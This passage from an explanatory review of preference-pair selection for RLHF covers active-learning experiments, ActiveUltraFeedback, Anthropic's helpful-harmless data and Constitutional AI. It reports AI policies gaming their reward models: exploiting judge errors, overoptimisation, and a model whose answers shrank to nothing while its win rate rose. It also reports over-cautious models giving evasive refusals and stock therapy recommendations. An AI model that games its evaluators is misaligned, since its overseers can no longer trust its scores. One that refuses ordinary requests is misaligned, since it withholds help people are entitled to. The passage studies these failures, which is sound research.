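| Online | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Highest choice variance among 16 |

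The information-directed method adds 100 small networks, or heads, to a shared language-model backbone. Each head scores all 16 responses, and the method selects the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the heads. The heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed training matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. Pair selection is only one of several changes behind this tenfold reduction. The online method without it already collects judgments on fresh responses, updates the reward model and the policy continuously, and trains the policy on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It also adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents the collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier online methods. The effect of pair selection is therefore best measured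 by comparing information-directed training with this online method. The two also differ in that information-directed training uses a larger scoring network, but that network did not help the other methods.

Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they report a figure only for the two combined. Crediting pair selection with the whole tenfold saving would therefore be a mistake.

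Selecting pairs with high choice variance helps partly because random selection would use some verdicts on responses that differ only in wording. In one example, a model was asked whether a passage about drinking water was positive or negative and gave several short answers. The pair with the lowest choice variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

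The paper's most striking figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. They then projected that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF. Their experiments stopped at 200,000.

This projection is very sensitive to b. The saving grows from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold. The curve also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, which the experiments cannot confirm.

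### When random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection. The researchers used online DPO to train four open models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges included DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger one; Beaver, a reward model built for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5.

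The active rule first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. Among the responses to those prompts, it then chose the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The table shows six of the 27 settings, each figure averaged over three runs. Win rates are against the model before DPO, as judged by the same judge used in training. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

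| Model, judge and prompts | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, general | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-2B, Beaver, harmlessness | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, Skywork, general | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
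| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa, general | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time matters less when people judge the pairs, since three minutes of computing may cost less than their time.

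The clearest case for active selection was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts. With two of the four judges, random pairs led to large average losses in benchmark accuracy, while active selection almost entirely avoided them. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may make training more stable in fragile models. The evidence is weak, because a single collapsed run out of three would explain the loss with the Beaver judge. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost about as much accuracy with active selection as with random pairs, and in the last row of the table only active selection led to a large loss.

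Some of these failures came from errors by the judge, which selecting better pairs cannot correct. In one Gemma-2B run with Beaver, the model's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70 per cent.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies tested nearly opposite rules. Asghari and colleagues select pairs on which an ensemble disagrees about the chance of winning. Oh and colleagues select the pair with the largest implicit reward gap, which is the pair whose winner the DPO policy predicts most confidently. A verdict against that prediction would cause a large correction, but such verdicts are rare if the policy is usually right. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, so their result is only weak evidence about choice variance.

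The experiments also differ in what they train. The Google DeepMind experiment uses verdicts to train a reward model, which then scores many responses that no judge has seen. DPO trains the policy directly on each verdict, so an informative pair has fewer ways to influence other responses. Each DPO run also used only about 10,000 comparisons and changed a small set of added weights, while the Google DeepMind experiment used up to 200,000 comparisons.

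Oh and colleagues explain their result by arguing that modern models have already learned so much that random pairs from the current policy provide enough signal. That could hold for the data and training method they used, but it can't be a general rule if selecting pairs by choice variance worked better than choosing them at random for a pretrained 9-billion-parameter model.

Both studies measure success mainly by win rate, and each uses the same judge to label the training pairs and to calculate that rate. A policy that exploited the judge's errors would therefore appear to improve. Oh and colleagues partly guard against this with their benchmarks. Neither study tests whether a reward model scores poor or unusual responses accurately, and even a large gain in win rate would not show that it does.

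### Responses outside the pool

The size of the pool limits how much a selection rule can help with rare behaviour. With 16 responses per prompt, a kind of answer that occurs once in 10,000 responses will appear in about 16 of 10,000 pools. The judge would see it about twice with random pairing and about 16 times with a rule that always selected it. In general, choosing two responses from a pool of N can make a rare behaviour at most N/2 times as frequent in the comparisons as random pairing would.

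Asghari and colleagues also restrict the pool of candidate responses by having the policy sample each token (a word or part of one) from the five most likely. A response that requires a less likely token at any point can never enter the pool, however uncertain the reward model would be about it.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Suppose each member's error in a score gap has two parts, a shared error with variance S and an individual error with variance E. Averaging m members gives an error with variance

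S + E/m.

If both variances are 1, three members reduce the total to 1.33 and 100 members to 1.01, but no number of members can bring it below 1. The disagreement between members reflects only E, so a developer who treated it as the full uncertainty would be most overconfident where the shared error is largest.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides the errors of a panel of judges in a similar way and finds that disagreement does not reveal an error they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that for well-built ensembles of unbiased reward models, the true reward of the trained policy approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√m, a guarantee that no longer holds when the models share mistakes.

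Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same limit in experiments. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models, but policies still exploited errors that every member made.

The 100 heads in the Google DeepMind experiment all use the same backbone's features. Asghari and colleagues give each head its own random starting function to keep the heads diverse, and they freeze the backbone while updating the heads. But if the backbone gives two answers identical features, every head scores them equally and the choice variance is zero. An answer that mentions a stiff neck could then get the same score as one that doesn't, and adding heads would not help. The design measure would not detect the difference either, because it depends on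 the same features.

### Pairs that the rule wrongly treats as settled

When an ensemble is confidently wrong, an information-based rule can stop the judge from correcting it. In the worked example, the members agree that the refusal beats advice with warnings, and as long as they do, choice variance never selects that pair. If every pool of 16 contained one answer of each kind, random pairing would compare them on about 1 prompt in 120, or roughly 167 times in 20,000 prompts, and the judge's verdicts would soon reveal the mistake.

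Verdicts on other pairs may still correct the scores through shared features. In the example, the members disagree about how the refusal compares with questions first, and a verdict on that pair could lower the refusal's score. But the rule selects that pair only if no other pair in the pool has a higher choice variance.

The rule can also neglect very poor answers, for a similar reason. If a pool contains a single misdiagnosis, every comparison with it is lopsided and has almost no choice variance, so the rule is unlikely to select it and its score may remain uncertain by several points. If the pool contains two dangerous answers, the members might disagree about which is worse, and the rule could select that pair as readily as two good answers. A rule that always includes the likely best answer would not select two dangerous ones.

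Confidence intervals based on past comparisons protect against some of these mistakes, because they stay wide until judges have compared responses that differ in the relevant features. This protection depends on the reward model's assumptions being correct. If the value of a feature varies with the prompt, a linear reward model can have a narrow interval around an average value that is wrong for many prompts. Zhao and Jun's algorithms would then treat the preferences for those prompts as already known.

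Adaptive selection also complicates the statistics, because the interval that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if earlier verdicts did not influence the choice of pairs. Their more elaborate algorithm therefore has the judges compare the selected pairs again and fits the final reward model only to the new verdicts. Developers who skip this step save labels but lose the guarantee. They also cannot reweight the data as they could with random pairs, because a rule that always takes the top-ranked pair gives every other pair no chance of selection.

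## A direct test of selection rules on language-model data

Most experiments on choosing pairs test one or two rules, and each experiment uses its own pool of responses, judge and measure of success. Melikidze and colleagues ran nine rules through a single pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback. They used each rule's pairs to train both a reward model and a policy, so they could test whether the same pairs suit both.

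### How the pipeline works

The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, in batches of 64.

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores every answer. The average is the estimated reward, and the spread gives a lower and an upper bound.
3. The selection rule picks two answers.
4. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average wins.
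5. The ensemble trains on the verdicts collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The researchers use the ensemble only to help choose pairs. Once the dataset is complete, they train a new reward model on it with the Bradley–Terry loss and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both start from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training.

They test the reward model on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model must score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The policy's score is its average on four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, precise instructions, common falsehoods and general helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0).

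### Five rules that use the ensemble

Suppose the ensemble gives these bounds for the answers to the headache question.

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis | −5 | −3 |
| Refusal | −2 | 2 |
| Plain advice | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Advice with warnings | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Questions first | 2 | 4 |

The pipeline's version of double Thompson sampling draws a possible reward for each answer from between its bounds and picks the answer with the highest reward. It then redraws until a different answer has the highest reward. Here, it pairs the answer that asks questions first with the one that gives advice with warnings.

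MaxMinLCB works with pessimistic win probabilities. The lowest plausible chance that A beats B is

σ(lower bound of A − upper bound of B).

For each answer, MaxMinLCB finds the opponent against which the lower bound on the answer's chance of winning is smallest. It then picks the answer for which this smallest bound is highest, together with that opponent. Here it picks "questions first", which has at least a 38 per cent chance of beating any opponent, and "advice with warnings", the opponent that gives this bound. Double Thompson sampling picks the same two answers.

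InfoMax picks the pair of responses with the widest range of plausible win probabilities. The refusal's chance of beating plain advice could be anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent, so InfoMax would show the judge those two responses.

Melikidze and colleagues designed the other two rules to find large differences in quality, following the delta learning hypothesis. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the highest answer in one random draw and the lowest in another. DeltaUCB does the same without randomness, choosing the pair with the highest value of

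σ(upper bound of A − lower bound of B).

In practice this usually means pairing the answer that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound. DeltaUCB would compare the answer that asks questions first with the misdiagnosis, and double reversed Thompson sampling would choose the same pair 94 per cent of the time.

The remaining four rules don't use the ensemble. One picks pairs at random. A second has the judge score all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst, which takes 15 times as many judge scores as random pairing. A third pairs the best of four random answers with one of the other three. The last always pairs an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B and counts the larger model's answer as the winner without using the judge.

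### Results

The table shows each rule's gain over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the policy benchmarks. The last two columns give the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected answers.

| Rule | Reward-model gain | Policy gain | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best against worst | +0.318 | +0.111 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
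| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.312 | +0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| InfoMax | +0.297 | +0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Best of four against a random other | +0.287 | +0.036 | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.230 | +0.016 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| Fixed strong and weak models | +0.100 | +0.137 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

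Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.02 for reward models or 0.008 for policies. By that standard, InfoMax was no better than random pairs for reward models, and the two rules that aim for low regret were worse than random pairs for both reward models and policies.

Their explanation is that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB do what dueling-bandit theorists designed them to do, which is to find excellent answers and compare them with other excellent answers. The two answers in a pair then differ by only 0.27 points on average for double Thompson sampling and 0.18 for MaxMinLCB, compared with 0.96 for random pairs, so the new model learns little from the verdicts about what makes an answer good.

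A further experiment supports this account for policies. When the researchers limited double reversed Thompson sampling to the 15 largest models, the policy gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090, so a smaller pool that mixed large and small models did much better than a larger pool of only large ones.

InfoMax's pairs had about half the average gap of random pairs, yet its reward model did at least as well, so low contrast can't be the whole explanation for the reward-model results. Melikidze and colleagues found that InfoMax often chose small, older models because the quality of their answers varied unpredictably. Its data therefore contained many mediocre and poor answers, whereas the data from double Thompson sampling contained few. Since most answers in RewardBench 2 are wrong, a reward model trained on few wrong answers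 would be at a disadvantage even if its training pairs had wider gaps.

This may also explain why double Thompson sampling did so well for Dwaracherla and colleagues. Their test was to find the best of 100 answers from one language model, which required fine distinctions among the best answers. RewardBench 2, by contrast, uses answers from 20 models and mostly tests whether a reward model can reject mistakes.

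### Why the fixed pair fails for reward models

The fixed pair gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the pair's narrow range, since every comparison involves the same two models. The pair has more contrast than random pairs do, with an average gap of 1.63 points.

The labels make this worse, because the larger model always wins. Once a reward model learns to recognise which model wrote each answer, its loss approaches zero, and further training teaches it almost nothing else. Adding more prompts doesn't remove the shortcut. On 272,000 prompts from Tülu 3, the reward-model gain was only 0.085 for the fixed pair, compared with 0.360 for random pairs.

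A policy can benefit from the same shortcut. DPO makes the policy more like the strong model and less like the weak one, and most of what separates a 32-billion-parameter model from a much smaller model in the same family is worth copying, so the policy can improve even if some labels are wrong. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple classifier trained to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. On average, the difference between the teachers points towards the correct classifier, even if both teachers are worse than the student. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely align with the student's, so training usually helps if it stops before the student starts to fit the teachers' mistakes.

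A reward model can't use the shortcut because it must score answers from many sources. Even in policy training, the fixed pair leads only because of its AlpacaEval 2.0 results. Without that benchmark, double reversed Thompson sampling has a slightly higher average gain (0.083 against 0.077).

### How reliable the reward-model ranking is

The advantage of the wide-gap rules over random pairs is less certain for reward models than for policies. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward-model gain averaged 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for double reversed Thompson sampling, close to the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The policy gains also fell, to 0.101 and 0.114, but were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

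Part of the drop may come from tuning. For each rule that uses the ensemble, the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best RewardBench 2 score. Even if all 12 were equally good, chance would put the highest score about 1.6 standard deviations above average. That is enough to explain the whole drop for double reversed Thompson sampling but only about a third of it for DeltaUCB, so the repeated runs may have used different settings, such as those tuned for policies.

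DeltaUCB did better on other prompts. The researchers tested all nine rules on four sets of prompts, one of which combined two of the others. DeltaUCB's reward model beat the one from random pairs on every set, by 0.023 to 0.061. Averaged over the four sets, the gains were 0.328 for best against worst, 0.319 for DeltaUCB, 0.306 for double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.283 for random pairs. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB averaged 0.233 and 0.224. The low scores of the regret-minimising rules are therefore better established than the exact order of the top rules. On one set, the original pairs, which other researchers had curated for reward models, beat all nine rules with a gain of 0.377.

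The ensemble also benefited from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, whose features its networks use. That model scores 75.5 per cent on RewardBench 2 according to Malik and colleagues, while the best reward model in the main experiment reached 62.9 per cent. The bounds that guided DeltaUCB therefore drew on a better reward model than the one its data produced, and a developer working in a new domain might not have a comparable model.

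The judge, Qwen3-235B, is another limitation. It is one of the 30 models whose answers it scores, and it agreed with human annotators on 62.7 per cent of comparisons in an AlpacaEval test. Melikidze and colleagues also tried labelling with a Skywork reward model, which scores 83.9 per cent on RewardBench 2 against the judge's 74.4, but the resulting policies were much worse.

### What RewardBench 2 leaves out

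A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that a reward model can correctly rank everything a policy might write. In the headache example, the benchmark might test whether the answer that asks questions first beats the misdiagnosis, the refusal and another wrong answer. It would not test whether the refusal beats the misdiagnosis, although that ranking matters whenever the policy writes neither of the better answers. One of the six domains does test whether a reward model treats several correct answers alike, but none tests whether it can tell which of two wrong answers is worse, so the benchmark favours selection rules that compare good answers with bad ones.

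Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between this score and success at picking the best of 16 answers was 0.87. They also used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning to train policies, each starting from the same Tülu 3 model. When the reward model and policy had the same origins and similar training prompts, every reward model scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 per cent produced a similarly good policy.

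Eight of the nine rules in the main experiment led to reward models within that range, so the differences between these models might have little effect on a policy's average benchmark score after reinforcement learning. Melikidze and colleagues did not test this. The differences might still matter for behaviour that those benchmarks miss.

The policy results also depend on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with identity preference optimisation (IPO) and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length and needs no reference model.

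| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| Fixed strong and weak models | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |

With SimPO, random pairs scored within 0.015 of the best rule, about one standard deviation across runs. With IPO, double Thompson sampling matched DeltaUCB, while InfoMax ruined the policy, reducing its mathematics score almost to zero. The large advantage of wide gaps over random pairs is therefore mostly specific to DPO.

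### Wide gaps and saturation

Even a saturated comparison shows which answer is better, so the success of wide gaps with DeltaUCB, which selects the pair that could be most one-sided, need not contradict the theory of saturation. The next table uses the Bradley–Terry model to show how many verdicts on one pair a developer needs to establish the winner with a margin of two standard errors, and how many to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.2 points.

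| True gap | Chance that one verdict is right | Verdicts to find the better answer | Verdicts to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 176 | 102 |
| 1 | 73% | 15 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 | 553 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1 | 10,100 |

ActiveUltraFeedback collects one verdict per pair, and RewardBench 2 mainly checks the order of answers. Both favour pairs with wide gaps in quality. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, for example when a policy can improve its usual answer slightly by accepting a small chance of a terrible one. Only one domain of RewardBench 2 depends on these sizes. Its questions have several correct answers, and a reward model gains credit if the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones. That would not show whether a terrible answer scores far enough below a mediocre one.

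Shared features also delay saturation, because wide-gap pairs usually differ more in the features that matter. If a single feature accounts for the whole gap, the information about its weight peaks at a gap of about 2.4 points, where the better answer wins 92 per cent of the time. Each wide-gap pair in the data comes from a different prompt, so the comparisons can also test different features, whereas a hundred comparisons of the same lopsided pair would mostly repeat the first result.

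The judge's biases matter as well. Suppose a judge overrates confident-sounding answers by half a point, and only the worse of two answers sounds confident. If the better answer leads by 0.3 points, the judge will prefer the worse one 55 per cent of the time. If it leads by 3 points, the judge will still choose it 92 per cent of the time. Asking the judge again doesn't correct a consistent bias. A reward model trained on close pairs can therefore learn more about the judge's biases than about quality.

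Whether a comparison is saturated also depends on what the reward model being trained has already learned. The ensemble may predict with certainty that the questions-first answer beats the misdiagnosis, but the new reward model starts with no preference between them and still has to learn it. This may be one reason InfoMax did no better than random pairs, even though it resembles the choice-variance rule that worked well for Asghari and colleagues. They used the same reward model to choose the pairs and to train the policy, so they collected verdicts on pairs for which that model's predictions were uncertain. InfoMax also calculates bounds for each answer separately. If the ensemble's networks differ in the same way on two answers, their estimates of the gap between the answers may match, but InfoMax would still treat the result as uncertain.

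The same distinction helps explain why Oh and colleagues found no consistent benefit from pairs with wide gaps in DPO's implicit reward, which measures how far training has already separated two answers. If the policy favours the winner by 3 points on that measure, DPO's correction is about a tenth as strong as when the policy has no preference (0.047 against 0.5), however different the answers are in quality. Oh and colleagues also drew their responses from a single policy, so their pool probably offered less contrast than one drawn from 30 models.

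Implicit and external measures of the gap often disagree. *Less is More* (2025) reports a weak correlation between them, and some pairs with a large positive implicit gap had a strongly negative gap according to an external reward model. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, measure how far the policy's implicit gap falls short of the external one. Training on pairs with a large shortfall worked better than selecting by existing measures. *Less is More* instead gives low priority to any pair for which either measure is small. Both methods favour a large external gap, but they differ on whether the implicit gap should also be large.

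Very close pairs did badly in other DPO experiments too. Xiao and colleagues trained one model to prefer answers two standard deviations above the mean to answers one standard deviation above it, and it scored 34.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the rejected answers were two standard deviations below the mean instead, the score was 48.2. Widening the gap further by rejecting the very worst of hundreds of answers was less effective. ActiveUltraFeedback has only 30 answers per prompt and a judge whose maximum score is 5, which may be why pairing the best answer with the worst shows no clear decline there.

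Saturation may still appear later in training. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DeltaUCB or double reversed Thompson sampling produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs. With IPO and SimPO, policies trained on wide-gap pairs reached their best performance early, whereas those trained on random pairs needed much more data to do well. This would be expected if policies quickly learn to tell good answers from bad ones using wide-gap pairs and then learn little more from them. Reward models improved more gradually, needing about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the whole original dataset. Melikidze and colleagues take the strong reward-model results from random pairs as a sign that variety matters more for reward models than large differences in quality.

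## How winners shape later questions in dialogues and repeated training rounds

In ActiveUltraFeedback, the judge's verdicts influence which answers it compares next, but the prompts and the 30 models that answer them stay the same. In two common settings, the judge's choices also change the prompts or responses in later comparisons. In a dialogue, the response the judge chooses becomes part of the conversation, and the responses it compares later continue from there. In repeated training, developers train the policy on past verdicts, and the new policy writes the responses for the next round.

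### Choosing the next turn of a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early assistant. A crowdworker typed a message and chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response.

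Developers can train a reward model equally well by asking raters to pick the more harmful or the less harmful of two responses, because they can record the less harmful one as the winner either way. The instruction affects the next turn, however, because the conversation continues from the response the rater picks.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. The assistant gives harmful instructions 30 per cent of the time, a flat refusal 60 per cent of the time, and a thoughtful refusal that explains the objection and asks what is worrying the user 10 per cent of the time. The worker sees two independent responses and considers thoughtful refusals both the best and the least harmful. The table shows which kind of response would come before the second turn.

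| Worker continues from | Harmful instructions | Flat refusal | Thoughtful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more harmful response | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| A random response | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The better response | 9% | 72% | 19% |

If the assistant's behaviour stays the same, the third turn follows two thoughtful refusals in 0.01 per cent of conversations when workers continue from the more harmful response, and in 3.6 per cent when they continue from the better one. In the first case, judges would almost never see how the assistant responds when a user argues with a thoughtful refusal. Choosing the response pairs differently at later turns would not help much, because few of the conversations leading up to them would contain thoughtful refusals.

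The same conversations also affected policy training, because Bai and colleagues took 137,000 of their reinforcement learning prompts from the comparison data, each ending where the assistant had to respond. In the red-teaming conversations, the policy was therefore trained on later turns that mostly followed the more harmful of two earlier responses.

### Over-cautious policies

Anthropic had workers choose the more harmful response so that the workers could fully explore how to trick the models. This suited its other research on harmful behaviour, but Bai and colleagues concluded that it was a poor way to teach good behaviour. Models could learn from the data what not to do, but beyond the first turn they could not learn what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might be. The researchers called the missing skill "hostage negotiation", which meant explaining why a request is harmful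 and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it.

Many policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A model can probably get a very good harmlessness score by answering harmful requests with a response such as "I can't answer that". To do this, it only has to learn to recognise those requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

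To see what had gone wrong, Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores for responses in the comparison data with its scores for the policy's responses to held-out prompts. The policy's scores stayed within the data's usual range on helpfulness prompts, but on red-teaming prompts they reached the upper tail, where the data contained few responses. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

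The score distributions show that training had moved the policy toward responses about which the reward model had little evidence. They do not show that those responses were bad, because the same reward model produced both sets of scores. The evidence that they were bad comes from the exaggerated responses themselves. The distributions also cannot show how much of the problem came from the direction of the conversations. If judges consider a plain refusal the least harmful response possible, more comparisons of the same kind will not teach a model to do anything better, whichever response the conversation continues from.

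Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future data, Bai and colleagues proposed that workers choose the best possible response to a harmful request. However, in early versions of the task, some workers found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and often made labelling errors. A developer could avoid this conflict by asking which response is better and then continuing from one of the two at random. The label would be the same, but later turns would follow a wider range of responses.

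### What Anthropic changed next

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human harmlessness labels with judgements by a language model.

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, criticised its answers according to written principles and revised them.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. This model then wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt.
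3. A judge model chose the better response according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle asked for the less harmful response, of the kind a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

This method changed the responses as well as the labels. The revised answers were rarely evasive, so the model that learned from them could supply thoughtful refusals for comparison. Each prompt also had only one comparison, so the judge's choice no longer decided how the conversation continued. A language model wrote some of the prompts from examples, but the other 42,496 came from conversations in which workers had tried to provoke harm, so some comparisons could still follow an earlier harmful response.

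According to *Constitutional AI*, the resulting assistant was virtually never evasive, and workers rated it as less harmful than the earlier kind of assistant at the same level of helpfulness. However, workers in these tests had instructions to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses. Workers in the earlier project did not, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Too much training could still make the new assistant overly harsh or lead it to add stock phrases telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

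*Constitutional AI* also reports that once a user made an objectionable request, the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. This would be expected if few conversations in its data returned to normal after a harmful turn. The paper attributes the problem mainly to the old instructions, under which workers rewarded evasion, and mentions choosing the more harmful response as another possible cause. Anthropic changed the judge, the instructions and the candidate responses together, so it is unclear from the improvement how much each had contributed.

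### When past winners write the next responses

Developers who use RLHF for commercial models usually update their preference data and reward models repeatedly, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bai and colleagues used an early version of this process, which they called iterated online RLHF.

1. They trained the best policy they could with the current reward model.
2. Workers compared responses from this policy.
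3. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy.
4. They repeated the process about once a week.

They expected the trained policy to write responses that scored near the top of the reward model's range, where the existing data were thin. Comparing these responses would then make the next reward model more accurate there. The table shows the three datasets they collected and the final reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from each.

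| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The initial assistant, usually showing the highest-scoring of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | A series of RLHF policies, over about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to better responses being harder to tell apart. If every pair in a dataset had the same reward gap and the reward model always scored the better response higher, an accuracy of 74 per cent would mean a gap of 1.05 points, and 67 per cent a gap of 0.71. Accuracy could therefore be lower because the responses were more closely matched, even if the reward model was equally good. But accuracy would also fall if the reward model had not learned the features that separate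 good responses from very good ones, and the overall figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Workers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained without online data, but the online policies had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. To remove these differences, the researchers trained two reward models on helpfulness data alone. One used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three datasets. They trained a policy with each reward model, using identical settings, and workers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixed data.

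This is good evidence that replacing some old comparisons with new ones helps even when the total stays the same. However, Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of their workers improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been better as well as covering better responses. Also, a third of the mixture was old data, so the experiment does not show that new comparisons alone would have been enough.

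The red-teaming data did not keep up with the policy in the same way. About 95 per cent of it came from the initial assistant, and none came from the RLHF policies. If these policies learned a new way to be harmful or over-cautious, no comparison in the data could have shown that it was bad.

### Two ways to measure overoptimisation

Asking workers to compare successive versions of a policy directly tests whether quality is still rising, but it is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues also used a cheaper test. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy with the first model and scored its responses with both. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the policy was exploiting the first model's errors. Larger reward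 models were harder to exploit.

As with an ensemble, the two reward models may share errors, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If thoughtful refusals are missing from one half of the data, they are probably missing from the other too.

When workers compared versions of the online policy, the gains were smaller than the reward model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the conversations differed. For the prediction, the policy had added a single response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas the conversations in the live tests contained earlier responses from the policies under comparison. The reward model's predictions came closer to the workers' preferences when the researchers applied the model to the live conversations. A policy's own earlier responses can therefore lead it into unfamiliar situations, even if users ask the same kinds of question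 as before.

### Overoptimisation over four rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated training with a simulated judge so that they could measure true reward throughout. The judge, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, supplied the "true" scores and labelled every comparison. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the comparisons had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model before training the policy again. They ran nearly every method with eight random seeds.

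They varied what each round carried over from earlier rounds.

| What carries over | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|
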